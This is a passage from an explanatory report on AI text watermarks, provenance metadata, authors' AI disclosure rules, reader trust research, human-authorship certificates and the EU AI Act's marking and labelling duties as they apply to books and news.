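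Google tested whether watermarking affects response quality by comparing user ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked text across nearly 20 million live Gemini responses. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, which is small enough to be chance. In a smaller test, people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Google ran both tests itself, and thumbs-up ratings are a crude measure of prose quality.

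Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two publicly available models. The watermark made no more difference to prose than changing the random seed, which is like asking the model to write the same thing again. Code correctness fell by three percentage points with one model and by too little to measure with the other, but detection on code was close to chance, so the watermark was nearly useless there. These results suggest that watermarking is unlikely to noticeably harm a novel, although the models tested were smaller than the ones companies sell.

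Even at the neutral setting, watermarking with a single fixed key makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. Each answer may be as good as before, but two authors who ask for the same kind of opening chapter could get more similar ones.

The dispute also concerned privacy. Anthropic says that its watermark cannot identify a user, organisation or chat, and the published method contains no such information. But a company that gave each customer a different key could trace a text to a customer by finding the matching key. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside experiment can distinguish that arrangement from a single shared key, so users have to take the company's word until there is an independent audit, which does not yet exist.

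### How often would a human text be flagged?

Text written without AI can match a watermark's key by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested flagging a text only if its match with the key is more than four standard deviations above chance, which gives a false positive rate of about three in 100,000. The published tests of SynthID-Text and textGrain used a much less strict false positive rate of 1%. The best detectors that don't rely on watermarks have false positive rates below 1% on English prose.

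The actual false-positive rate can also be higher than the advertised one, as Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, which tested ten watermarks for text and images. One cause is that many guarantees hold only on average over all possible keys, while a company uses one key for everything. If 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average is 1%, but a company with one of the bad keys will wrongly flag one human text in ten. For textGrain, the average over 1,000 keys stayed near 1%, but the rate for some keys was well above that.

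SynthID's detector sets its threshold using a sample of unmarked text, so its false positive rate holds only for similar text. When Dao and colleagues tested it on Python code, the false positive rate exceeded the target with every key they tried. A threshold set on web pages might also be wrong for a novel full of dialect, though nobody appears to have published such a test. Dao and colleagues had to rebuild OpenAI's detector from its technical report and calibrate SynthID's themselves, so their results are a reason for caution but do not measure the companies' own error rates.

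For watermarks like textGrain, one proposal is to use a stricter threshold. To keep the overall risk at 1%, a company could allow a 0.5% chance of having drawn a bad key and a 0.5% false positive rate with a good one. Multiplying the two gives the new threshold, under which the detector would flag a text only if fewer than one in 40,000 random keys would match it at least as well. In the one-round example, this would catch fewer than a third of watermarked 200-word passages but about four in five 400-word ones. The correction does not work for SynthID's detector, because that detector's problem is the sample.

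A stricter threshold hardly reduces the chance of detecting a watermark in a whole book. In the one-round example, an 80,000-word novel that a model wrote and nobody edited would score about 70 standard deviations above chance.

Watermarks may also be fairer to people writing in a second language. Plain, predictable English raised the scores of the detectors that wrongly flagged Chinese students' essays in 2023, but it does not by itself make a text match a secret key. A key that happens to favour common phrases could still cause errors. According to Nemecek and colleagues, OpenAI was also concerned in 2024 that more of non-native speakers' text would correctly carry a mark, because they rely more on AI for help with their writing.

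### What a positive result shows

Each watermark key can identify text from only one developer. Anthropic's detector cannot recognise text from Google's Gemini, even though both companies use versions of SynthID-Text. Someone who does not know which model an author might have used has to run a separate check for each developer, and each check adds to the risk of a false positive.

A match also doesn't show how the model was used. Anthropic states that its watermark cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this." This matters most in cases like *Shy Girl*, where Mia Ballard says that someone who edited her manuscript used AI. A watermark would be consistent with both her account and her accusers'.

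A watermark is less likely to reveal light editing. When Claude proofreads a paragraph, it writes the whole paragraph out again, but most of the words repeat the person's, so the model has almost no choice about them. Only the corrections can carry the mark, and, as Anthropic notes, there may be too few of them in a short article to detect.

In a novel, even a light AI edit may change enough words to trigger a watermark detector. Suppose a model changes 5% of the words in an 80,000-word manuscript, or 4,000 words. If the candidates differ half the time at those 4,000 words and never elsewhere, the book would score 3.5 standard deviations above chance in the one-round tournament. That could easily count as a match, although a person chose 95% of the words and Amazon would not require a declaration. A fully generated novel would score about 70, so a publisher who saw the score could tell the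 two apart. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a watermark. Nemecek and colleagues ask developers to provide a confidence score instead of a yes or no, and a publisher would need one to judge a long manuscript fairly.

Checking a novel in parts, by chapter or by page, can also help. A single generated page of 500 words would score 5.6 standard deviations above chance if tested alone, but only 0.4 if the detector averaged it over the whole novel. A page-by-page check needs a much stricter threshold, though, because running so many tests raises the risk of a false positive.

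Someone could also forge a watermark. UNU's analysis cites researchers at ETH Zurich who in 2024 tried to put false watermarks on human-written text and succeeded over 80% of the time. They attacked earlier watermarks, and it is unclear how well current ones would resist. The risk still matters because anonymous accounts already campaign against individual authors, and it is another reason not to cancel a contract on a watermark match alone.

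A watermark could add most to ordinary detectors in translation, because they often miss machine-translated text. When Claude translates a novel, it chooses every word, so the translation carries its mark even if a person wrote the original. Dathathri and colleagues also found that SynthID-Text works consistently across languages, unlike many ordinary detectors. If a publisher had used a watermarked model for a French romance and kept most of the model's wording, someone with the right detector could find out, even if the title page named only a human translator. The match would not show how carefully that translator had checked the text.

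### What a missing mark shows

A missing watermark does not show that a person wrote the text. The author may have used an older model, a model from a company that does not watermark its output, or ChatGPT outside the EU. Text from models that people run on their own computers may also be unmarked, because users control the software that picks the words. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing watermarks on such models is difficult.

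Editing can also remove a watermark. According to Rijo, OpenAI's detection rate dropped to 17% after changes to a quarter of the words. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its mark completely but that a full rewrite will. Editing has this effect whether or not the editor is trying to hide anything. A post-editor who reworks most of a machine translation may leave too little of the pattern to detect, but by then much less of the wording is the machine's.

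Translating a marked text can also remove the watermark, because the translation uses different words. If a model writes a novel in English and a person translates it into Dutch, the Dutch edition may have no watermark, although the model invented the plot and characters. Because a watermark is evidence only of who chose the words, a detector tends to flag text that a model wrote even when the ideas came from a person.

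The absence of a watermark means slightly more if the circumstances are known. Suppose an author says that a long chapter is the unedited output of a particular Claude model that reliably marks its text. If Anthropic's detector found no watermark, that would be evidence against the claim. But in most disputes, nobody knows which model was used or how much the text was edited afterward.

### Signed information attached to files

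Claude attaches signed provenance metadata, in an open format called C2PA, to supported files it creates, such as PNG, JPEG and SVG images. Software can use the signature to check that the metadata came from Anthropic and that nobody has altered it since. This makes the metadata more reliable than the ordinary file details in Orélien's case, which anyone can edit. But it records only that Claude processed the file and does not identify the user.

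Anyone can check a file with Anthropic's free Claude Content Checker. OpenAI offers a public checker for images and audio, which may carry C2PA metadata or a SynthID watermark. OpenAI says in its help pages that watermarks generally give less context than metadata, and it recommends using both where possible.

Metadata is also easy to lose by accident. Converting or re-saving a file can strip it, and a screenshot does not copy it. It helps little with novels, because pasting a chapter from a chatbot into a word processor transfers the text without any metadata. It could be more useful for a book's cover, if the publisher checks the original image file before the designer edits it.

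## What must authors declare, and what does declaring cost them?

Authors must usually tell Amazon or their publisher if AI wrote part of a book, and must tell the US Copyright Office if they register the work. None of these rules requires a label that buyers can see. In experiments, people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, but an AI label had no clear effect on how much readers enjoyed a very short story.

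### Who asks about AI, and who checks the answer

| Rule | Who hears the answer | Who checks it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon KDP's guidelines | Amazon | Amazon screens books with software and human reviewers | Amazon rejects or removes the book; the author can appeal |
| Authors Guild's model contract | The publisher | The publisher, if it chooses | The publisher can claim breach of contract |
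| Sara O'Keefe's agency contract | The agent | The agent, by asking questions, reading drafts and running detectors | The agent drops the author |
| US copyright registration | The Copyright Office and anyone who looks up the record | An examiner, who may write to the applicant | The Office can cancel the registration, and a court can disregard it |

Amazon KDP asks about AI whenever an author publishes a book or republishes an edited one. It can request more information before the book goes on sale, but it does not say whether it checks authors' answers with a detector. Its guidelines set no separate penalty for a false answer. Mary Rasenberger, chief executive of the Authors Guild, says in a statement that appears in Friedman's *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification* that the guild tried to persuade Amazon to show buyers the answers, but Amazon "still refuses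 to make the info public".

Publishers have traditionally relied on a warranty, a promise in the contract that the work is the author's own. After *Shy Girl*, The New York Times found that every major publisher it contacted required "original" work, largely for copyright reasons, according to FutureParty's *Shy Girl Novel Is Pulled From Publishing*. The word "original" fits AI poorly, because a chatbot's sentence may copy nobody and still not be the author's. Hachette goes further and tells authors to disclose any use of AI during writing, according to Risk Management Magazine's *Recent Publishing Controversy Highlights Companies' Need for AI Use Policies*.

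The Authors Guild's *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses* require the author to disclose any AI-generated text and to include no more than a trifling amount or, in an alternative wording, 5%. In an 80,000-word novel, 5% is 4,000 words, or roughly a chapter. Another clause forbids the publisher from using AI to substantially edit the manuscript. This protects authors as well as readers, since a novelist can't keep a promise about AI text if an editor is adding it. For translations, the guild would let a human translator use AI as a tool only if the translator "reviews and approves" each word.

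An author's promise may be the only check on AI use. According to SmarterArticles, Jerry Falade's agents asked him about AI but ran no detector because they found his explanation clear and credible. They withdrew his novel when they could no longer substantiate his account. Some small presses now run the detector Pangram on their contracted authors' books. After talking to several of these presses, Friedman guessed that the share of non-fiction works containing some AI text was approaching 25% to 50%. If that guess is roughly right, many authors seem to sign these contracts without taking the AI clause literally.

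Prizes also depend on entrants' honesty. The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association adopted a strict policy against AI for its Nebula Awards, and the obvious sanction for breaking it is to exclude the work. Friedman objected that the policy is not a real one unless the association enforces it with outside detection software. A detector's flag alone would be a bad reason to disqualify anyone, but a prize has only a handful of finalists, so its organisers could test each text and then ask for drafts.

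The U.S. Copyright Office has the fullest rule. Its *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) says applicants have "a duty to disclose" AI-generated content and must briefly describe what the human author contributed. They must exclude AI text from their claim if it is more than trifling, and they may not list the AI or its developer as an author just because they used it. A simple general statement is enough, according to the Office's *Registration of Works with AI Transcript*, and an examiner will write to the applicant if the Office needs more.

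This rule covers cases that Amazon's does not. An author who has AI reword a finished draft can truthfully tell Amazon there is nothing to declare, yet may have to exclude a lot of AI wording from the registration. The registration is a public record, so buyers could in principle check it before buying a book, though few are likely to.

### Why publishers care who chose the words

A publisher that pays for a novel buys an exclusive right to sell it, and US copyright provides that right only for what a person created. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which left in place an appeals court's ruling that copyright requires a human author, according to SmarterArticles.

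Suppose a model wrote 20,000 words of an 80,000-word novel. The author can still own the other 60,000 words, any creative arrangement of the whole, and any sufficiently creative changes to the model's passages. Someone who pirated the entire book would infringe copyright. But under US law, a rival who reprinted only the model's passages probably would not, so the publisher has paid for an exclusive right that covers only part of the text.

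A rival would struggle to find the passages that copyright doesn't protect, because only the author may know which ones the model wrote. The danger for the publisher is a lawsuit in which the other side demands to know how the author wrote the book. A court may disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information and the truth would have led the Copyright Office to refuse it. The Office would register a novel that is three-quarters human-written but limit the claim to the human part, so this penalty mainly threatens people who register books that are almost entirely AI-generated. The Office can also cancel a registration if the applicant left out essential information.

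Some agents and publishers tell authors that any AI assistance forfeits copyright, which Friedman says is untrue. But even a small gap in copyright can matter to a publisher that doesn't know how large it is. A declaration lets the publisher adjust the price, ask for a rewrite or decline the book, so publishers want one even when they don't plan to tell readers.

### Does disclosure cost the person who discloses?

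Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments on whether people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI. Accounts of the total sample differ, with Verdict putting it at over 5,000 people and another researcher's summary at more than 3,000. The experiments covered professors, managers, job applicants and artists, among others. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives three results:

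- Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less after the designer disclosed AI use.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to reduced legitimacy, meaning that people saw the work as less proper once they knew AI was involved. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory prevented the loss. The finding on compulsory disclosure matters for labelling rules because it suggests that readers penalise even authors who had no choice about disclosing. The penalty was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

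The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* reports that being exposed by someone else for using AI reduced trust even more than disclosing it did. An author is therefore better off disclosing AI use than being found out, but best off if nobody ever knows.

These studies measured trust in a person, not enjoyment of a text. A graphic designer's clients pay for skill and judgement, whereas a reader may never think about the novelist. Trust matters more in news, where *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* found that only some AI disclosures lowered it, depending on how much detail they gave.

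### The same prose under different labels

To separate dislike of a label from dislike of the writing, Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, showed people the same stories and changed only the stated author. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote both stories, each about 200 words long. The 300 American participants each read one story under a line naming a human author, a line naming Claude, or no author line. Todasco and Cesare analysed the answers of the 254 who remembered the label and the story correctly.

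| Label | Average rating (out of 7) | Typical guess at the time spent writing |
|---|---|---|
| Human author | 4.72 | 148 minutes |
| Claude | 4.52 | 6 minutes |
| No author line | 4.37 | 75 minutes |

The differences in rating were small enough to be due to chance, and the stories with no author line were rated lowest, not those labelled as AI. But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest penalty for the AI label. Based on the published averages and spreads, the label's true effect could be anything from a loss of about 0.6 points to a gain of about 0.2.

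The label had a much clearer effect on how much work readers thought had gone into the story. Those who thought it took more work also tended to enjoy it more, though this doesn't show that one caused the other. Readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story if it carried Claude's name, while those with a high opinion showed little or no such reluctance. A novelist whose readers dislike AI may therefore lose more from a label than the average results suggest.

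In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 556 people to choose between human and AI writing. The human texts were 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one dull anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage, and participants chose which of the two better matched a given style. One group saw no authors' names, another saw the correct ones, and a third saw them swapped.

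| Authors' names | Share choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

A little arithmetic separates the two effects. If the writing alone would give GPT-4 a share *t*, and a label moves choices by *b* points towards whichever version seems human, then:

*t* − *b* = 47.8 and *t* + *b* = 61.5

so *t* is about 54.7% and *b* about 6.9 points. The value of *t* is close to the 55.3% that people actually chose without labels, which suggests that the model is reasonable. Readers slightly preferred GPT-4's versions, and the honest label was enough to cancel the preference.

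Queneau's fame may explain some of the label's effect, since the label named him as well as saying the passage was human-written. The researchers also tested neutral labels, but only on AI models acting as judges. The models were more biased than people, choosing GPT-4's version 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% when they were swapped. A publisher or prize organiser that screens entries with a chatbot should therefore not show it the authors' AI declarations.

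Other blind tests also find no general dislike of AI prose. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports that in a New York Times quiz taken by more than 86,000 readers, 54% preferred the AI passages. The study's own evaluations were all blind, so it could not test whether disclosure would remove the preference. It raises the possibility that buyers would choose a labelled AI book anyway if it were cheap enough.

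### What buyers do when nobody tells them

Sales figures are better evidence than ratings of a 200-word story, but books on sale rarely carry AI labels. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran Pangram on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and matched the results to Amazon sales. None of the books came with a disclosure of whether it contained AI text.

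Books in which Pangram flagged more than a quarter of the text made up 20% of the sample but only 12.1% of sales in the period up to 90 days after release. Those with no flagged text made up 62.9% of the sample and 71.7% of sales. On average, a heavily flagged book sold about half as many copies as one with no flagged text. The books carried no AI label, so buyers could not have been reacting to one. They may have disliked the books, but the authors may also have had fewer existing fans or spent less on advertising.

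Although AI-heavy books sell weakly on average, the best-selling one took in $643,000 in a year, before Amazon's cut, from just over 80,000 sales. By the second quarter of 2026, AI-heavy books made up about a fifth of all sales in the sample, up from almost none in early 2023. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that not disclosing AI use may have given these books an advantage, but say they lack the data to show it.

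Readers seldom say publicly that they suspect AI wrote a book. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, drawn from the reviews that other customers found most helpful. Only 4.4% voiced this suspicion. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI, but no more than 6% in any other category. One book kept an average of 4.1 stars even though half of its critical reviews alleged AI authorship, so someone who looked only at the stars would have had no warning.

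Most of those books were non-fiction, and the reviewers' suspicions may have been wrong. Dibia found that some reviewers used "AI-generated" simply as an insult for shallow writing, while others pointed to specific evidence, such as chatbot replies left in the text or an author who did not seem to exist. An author who removes such traces probably has little to fear from reviews.

### When silence pays

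Suppose a self-published novelist used AI to write a book and expects to earn $10,000 from it. A visible label would cut sales by 15%, so declaring costs $1,500 for certain. If the novelist says nothing and someone finds out, the shop removes the book and the novelist loses all $10,000. The 15% is only an illustration, because no experiment described here measured how a label affects book sales.

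| Chance of discovery | Average loss from hiding | Loss from declaring |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $200 | $1,500 |
| 15% | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| 30% | $3,000 | $1,500 |

In general, hiding pays on average whenever:

chance of discovery < cost of declaring / cost of discovery

Suppose that 100 authors are in this position, that half of them declare, and that the chance of discovery is 2%. The 50 who declare lose $75,000 in total. On average, one of the 50 who hide their use of AI is found out and loses $10,000. The honest half bears 88% of the total loss, although both halves used AI in the same way. Coral Hart cites death threats as her reason for advising authors to keep quiet about AI, but under such a rule her advice also makes financial sense.

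A shop could make declaring cheaper than hiding AI use by raising either the penalty or the chance of discovery. With a 2% chance, discovery would have to cost the author more than $75,000, which is far more than the book earns, so raising the chance is more practical. If the shop tested one book in five at random, with a detector that catches 95% of AI-written novels, the chance would be 19% and the average loss from hiding would be $1,900, which is more than declaring would cost. The shop would need a fair appeal process because the detector would sometimes be wrong. The detector would also miss many books that AI had only partly written.

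KDP currently doesn't show buyers whether an author has declared AI use, so declaring it doesn't reduce sales. Authors therefore have little reason to lie, except perhaps a fear that Amazon will one day publish their answers. A public label would be more useful to readers but would give authors more reason to hide their AI use.

Authors have a stronger incentive to hide AI use in traditional publishing, where an honest answer can end the deal. Suppose a publisher that forbids AI text offers an advance of $100,000, and discovery would cost the author that advance plus $50,000 in future work. The author does better financially by hiding AI use unless the chance of discovery is above two in three. Publishers that rely on authors' own statements to enforce a ban therefore tend to reject people who admit to AI use and accept those who lie. They can correct this by testing manuscripts before they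 sign, when a wrong result leads to a conversation with the author instead of a public scandal. They could also promise that, after an early admission, they will ask for a rewrite or lower their offer instead of automatically rejecting the book.

These calculations leave out conscience. Rasenberger says that in her experience most authors are honest, and many people would declare AI use whatever the consequences. The disadvantages of declaring therefore fall mainly on them.

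### Certificates of human authorship

Authors who don't use AI can try to declare that, even if those who do use it have good reasons not to disclose it. The Authors Guild launched its "Human Authored" mark for members in January 2025 and opened it to other authors in March 2026. Britain's Society of Authors began a version of the scheme the same month. Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026) describes Books By People, a British company that has certified publishers since 2025. Another private service, Verify My Writing, uses Pangram to certify texts.

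| Certificate | What it claims | What the certifier verifies | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild | People wrote all but a trifling amount of the text | The author's identity | Nobody for members' books; other authors pay $10 a title |
| Society of Authors | The author did not use generative AI, except for help such as spelling or research | That the author has signed a declaration | Free to authors |
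| Books By People | People conceived and wrote the publisher's books | The publisher's editorial practices and some sample titles | The publisher, by an annual fee |
| Verify My Writing | The text scored at least 95 out of 100 for human writing | The text, with a detector | The writer |

The details come from the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*, the Australian Society of Authors' *The latest AI developments* (2026), Rare Book Monthly, Books By People's *Become a Certified Publisher* and Friedman.

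To certify a book with the Authors Guild, an author proves their identity, signs a licence promising that the text qualifies, and receives a registration number that anyone can look up. The Guild does not examine the book. Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* reports that authors "submit their work for third party verification", but the third party verifies only the author's identity.

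A false promise breaches the licence and infringes the guild's trademark, and it may be consumer fraud. Friedman objected that certification without independent verification is not meaningful. She is less worried about scammers than about ordinary authors who are less than truthful about their AI use or believe that their own use is acceptable. Rasenberger replied that few authors would risk "hundreds of thousands of dollars" in liability to get the mark fraudulently.

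The calculation for labels also applies to the mark. At a 2% chance of discovery, a liability of $200,000 is an average cost of $4,000, so an author would cheat only if the mark brought in more than that. At present it probably doesn't. Friedman knows of no study showing that certified books sell better, and says publishers do not seem eager to certify. So the mark may be fairly reliable because it is worth so little. If buyers began to pay more for certified books, authors would have more reason to cheat, and a signed promise would be weaker evidence.

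The guild has also changed which uses of AI it allows. An earlier version of its FAQ allowed AI for outlining and brainstorming as long as no AI text appeared in the book. The Authors Guild's *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* reports that authors complained about similar wording in the scheme's terms. The current FAQ permits such use only "at a very high level" and says that developing characters or plot with AI is outside the spirit of the scheme. Wiggin's summary of the British version still lists brainstorming as permitted. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* describes Authortegrity, a service then still in planning, which intended to certify books as human-authored if people had created at least half of the content. A buyer who sees "human" on a cover would need to know which definition applied.

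Few books carry the guild's mark. By March 2026 more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub. American publishers and self-publishers registered 4.17 million titles in 2025 alone. A buyer can therefore infer almost nothing from a missing mark, but Friedman quotes an author who worries that shoppers will assume AI wrote the unmarked books.

The guild agrees that it would be better to label AI-generated books, and presents its mark as something authors can use until shops or legislators require such labels. Until then, authors who did not use AI have to do the paperwork, sign the legal promise and sometimes pay a fee. Their promise may also be false without their knowing it, since an editor could have used AI on the manuscript. Rasenberger says the liability applies to authors who know that a book contains AI text, so an author deceived by an editor would probably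 not be liable.

The guild says it does not test manuscripts because it knows of no truly reliable way to do so. That reason is weaker now that the best detectors almost never flag long English prose written by people. The guild could test a random sample of certified books and ask to see the drafts of any that are flagged. The mark would then rest on more than the author's word, but testing would cost more than the present $10 fee can cover, as Rasenberger expects of any detection service.

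## What does the law require?

European Union law requires AI developers to mark the text their systems generate so that software can recognise it. Publishers must add a visible label only if the text informs the public about a matter of public interest and no person has properly reviewed it. An AI-written novel therefore usually needs no visible label, and neither does an AI-drafted news story that an editor has checked. China's rules require labels on much more text, while California's don't cover text.

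### Who must mark and who must label

Both European duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest".

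The European Commission explains how it interprets these duties in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But they are intended to shape how national authorities enforce the rules, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

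Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, gave developers whose systems were already on the EU market until 2 December to start marking, but deployers got no extension for labels. Whether a text needs a label depends on its publication date. An article that a website generated in June 2026 needs a label if it was published in September, but not if it was published in July.

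The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, while a small publisher with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000. If authorities treat a self-published author as a small business, one who earns €20,000 a year from unlabelled AI health guides risks a fine of at most €600, which is a weak deterrent. National authorities enforce most of the rules, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them.

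The duty to mark applies to developers outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. It covers finished systems, such as chatbots, but not bare models. The European Commission encourages companies to include marking in models they release for others to build on, but does not require it. A novelist who runs a downloaded model at home may therefore get unmarked text without anyone having broken the law.

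A deployer is the person or organisation that takes responsibility for using an AI system and for how it is used. Only professional use counts, which includes any activity that regularly earns the user money, so a self-published author can be a deployer but a student using AI for homework is not. When a newspaper's staff use AI, the deployer is the newspaper, not the individual journalist. Shops and platforms that only distribute a text are not deployers, nor is a company that commissions work without deciding whether or how its contractor uses AI.

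By that reasoning, a publisher that unknowingly buys an AI-written manuscript has no duty under Article 50(4), although the manuscript's author may. HarperCollins France, by contrast, knowingly chose an agency that translates with AI, so it would probably count as a deployer, though that matters only if the text is of a kind that needs a label.

The freelance writer of the Chicago Sun-Times reading list did not tell the distributor or the newspaper that he had used AI. If this had happened in Europe, any duty to label the list would probably have been his. The European rule therefore depends on the honesty of the person with the most to lose from disclosure, as do authors' declarations to publishers.

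### What must carry a machine-readable mark

Article 50(2) covers text that mixes human and AI writing as well as text that a model wrote alone. It exempts systems that help with "standard editing" or do not substantially alter what the user supplied. The European Commission also excludes source code and very short output, such as single words and image captions.

Correcting grammar and lightly polishing style need no mark, but summarising a text does. Rewriting is less clear. The Commission says in one paragraph that editing goes too far if it materially affects a text's "meaning, style or intent", but its example of rewriting that needs a mark is text whose "style, structure and meaning" all change. The law firm William Fry summarises the example with "or" in place of "and". The difference matters to a novelist who has a model reword every chapter without changing the plot. The style has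 changed but the meaning largely has not, so the output needs a mark under the general test but arguably not under the example. The general test seems a better guide than a single example. It would also cover the fully reworded draft that Amazon's rules let through.

The law requires developers both to mark AI-generated content and to provide a means of detecting it, which the Commission says must be available to people who may be exposed to the content. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their watermark detectors for text, which is hard to reconcile with that requirement. The companies could reply that the Act requires only what is technically feasible, or that open access would help people learn to remove the marks. No court has yet ruled on this question.

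Shops do not have to check for marks or show them to customers, and a mark in a novel is of little use to a buyer who cannot see it. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people identify AI content, but it cannot require this under Article 50. In an article that Uuk summarises, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge says developers will have to work with platforms to make marks visible.

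### How AI translation became exempt

The Commission changed its position on translation within three months. The European Commission (2026) published draft guidelines in May that listed "AI-generated translations and summaries of text" among the changes that need a mark. The law firm Covington (2026) therefore told readers that translations were substantive changes. The July version lists "AI-generated translations of text" among the changes that don't need a mark, alongside spellchecking and grammar correction, but still requires a mark for summaries.

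The guidelines give no reason for the change. The Commission says it considered responses to the draft, which it had opened for consultation until 3 June, but does not connect any of them with translation. The May draft also required a mark for blurring a face or colouring a black-and-white photograph, and the July version dropped both requirements. The translation exemption may therefore be part of a general narrowing of the duty rather than a considered judgement about books.

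One argument for exempting AI translation is that the Act exempts systems that do not substantially alter the input "or the semantics thereof", and a good translation keeps the meaning. Vlasiuk found that AI translations of novels kept most of the original's meaning, which fits this argument. The argument is weaker for summaries, which always leave something out.

But the Commission's test includes style, and a translation replaces every word. Readers preferred the smoothness and naturalness of human translations of novels, and both are matters of style. Treating translation like spellchecking makes sense for a safety leaflet but not for literary prose.

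Developers may still mark translations despite the exemption. Watermarks in general-purpose models, such as Claude's, apply to translations too, and separating translations from other output would take extra work. The exemption benefits developers of dedicated translation software most. Amazon, for example, appears to have no duty under Article 50(2) to mark books translated with Kindle Translate, so its "Kindle Translate" label remains voluntary.

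An AI translation can still need a visible label, because Article 50(4) has no exception for standard editing. The European Commission says a publisher may leave a label off an AI-supported translation of an article if the translation "has undergone human review". This implies that an unreviewed translation of a public-interest article needs a label. A news site may therefore have to tell readers that AI translated a story even though the AI's developer did not have to mark the translation. This is odd, but it protects readers better than exempting translation from both duties would.

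### What counts as human review

A deployer can leave the label off a public-interest text if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility, which means ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it.

Review means deliberately examining the substance of the text. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and does so in practice. A spelling check, a written editorial policy or an editor's quick approval is not enough, and neither is a review by another AI system followed by a superficial human one.

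The July guidelines are stricter than the May draft in two ways. They make fact-checking a minimum requirement, and they end the exemption if AI substantially changes the text after the review. A newspaper that uses AI to substantially shorten an approved story must therefore review it again or label it. This closes a loophole but also affects ordinary newsroom work, where editors may cut a story minutes before publication.

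The European Commission also says that the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility should be easy to find. They can appear in a website's terms and conditions or on a book's copyright page. Readers can then see who is responsible for mistakes, but not whether AI wrote the text.

The guidelines do not require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who generated the text. A doctor could generate an article on diabetes with a model, check every claim herself and publish it under her own name without a label. The exemption would be reasonable if false information were the only danger, but some of her patients may assume that she wrote the article herself, and her fact-checking does not correct that assumption.

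*Hypnocracy*, the book credited to a philosopher who does not exist, came out before the rules applied. Its subject, political manipulation, is plainly of public interest. If a publisher brought out such a book today and a competent editor had checked its facts, it would seem to need no AI label under Article 50(4), even with an invented author on the cover. The exemption deals with accuracy and accountability, but the deception in *Hypnocracy* was about who wrote it.

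Outsiders will also struggle to tell whether a publisher qualifies. An unlabelled article may be human-written, AI-written and reviewed, or AI-written and illegally unlabelled, and all three look the same to a reader. Invented sources are one of the few visible clues. Deloitte's report to the Australian government contained several. If a European ministry published a similar report on its welfare system, it would be hard to argue that a reviewer had checked the facts.

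### The rules applied to four texts

The table assumes that the texts are new, that a professional published them in the EU, and that the Act covers the AI systems involved.

| Text | Must the developer mark it? | Must the deployer label it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written novel | Yes | Usually not, because its purpose is not to inform the public |
| Post-edited AI translation of a novel | No, since the July guidelines | Usually not, for the same reason |
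| AI-drafted news story that an editor has fact-checked | Yes | No, if someone holds editorial responsibility |
| AI-written health article that nobody has reviewed | Yes | Yes |

Coral Hart, who produces romances with AI, advises other authors not to disclose their use of AI unless the law starts to require it. Article 50 does not appear to require disclosure for romances sold in Europe. AI-written cover copy for a novel needs no label either, because the European Commission excludes advertisements and product descriptions unless they make claims about subjects such as health or consumer safety.

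If the translated book were instead about a subject such as climate policy, whether the publisher needed a label would depend on the post-editor's work. Checking the translation against the original would probably count as review, though the guidelines do not explain how fact-checking applies to a translator, who is not normally responsible for the author's claims. A copy-edit done without consulting the original should not count.

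In the news example, the need for a label depends on what the editor did. The AI-generated live summaries that Politico published in the United States without human editing would have needed one under the European rules. The Wall Street Journal could have published Stanley Druckenmiller's AI-written opinion article without a label if its editors had checked the facts. If AI had only corrected the grammar of a journalist's own story, the AI's developer would not have had to mark the text either.

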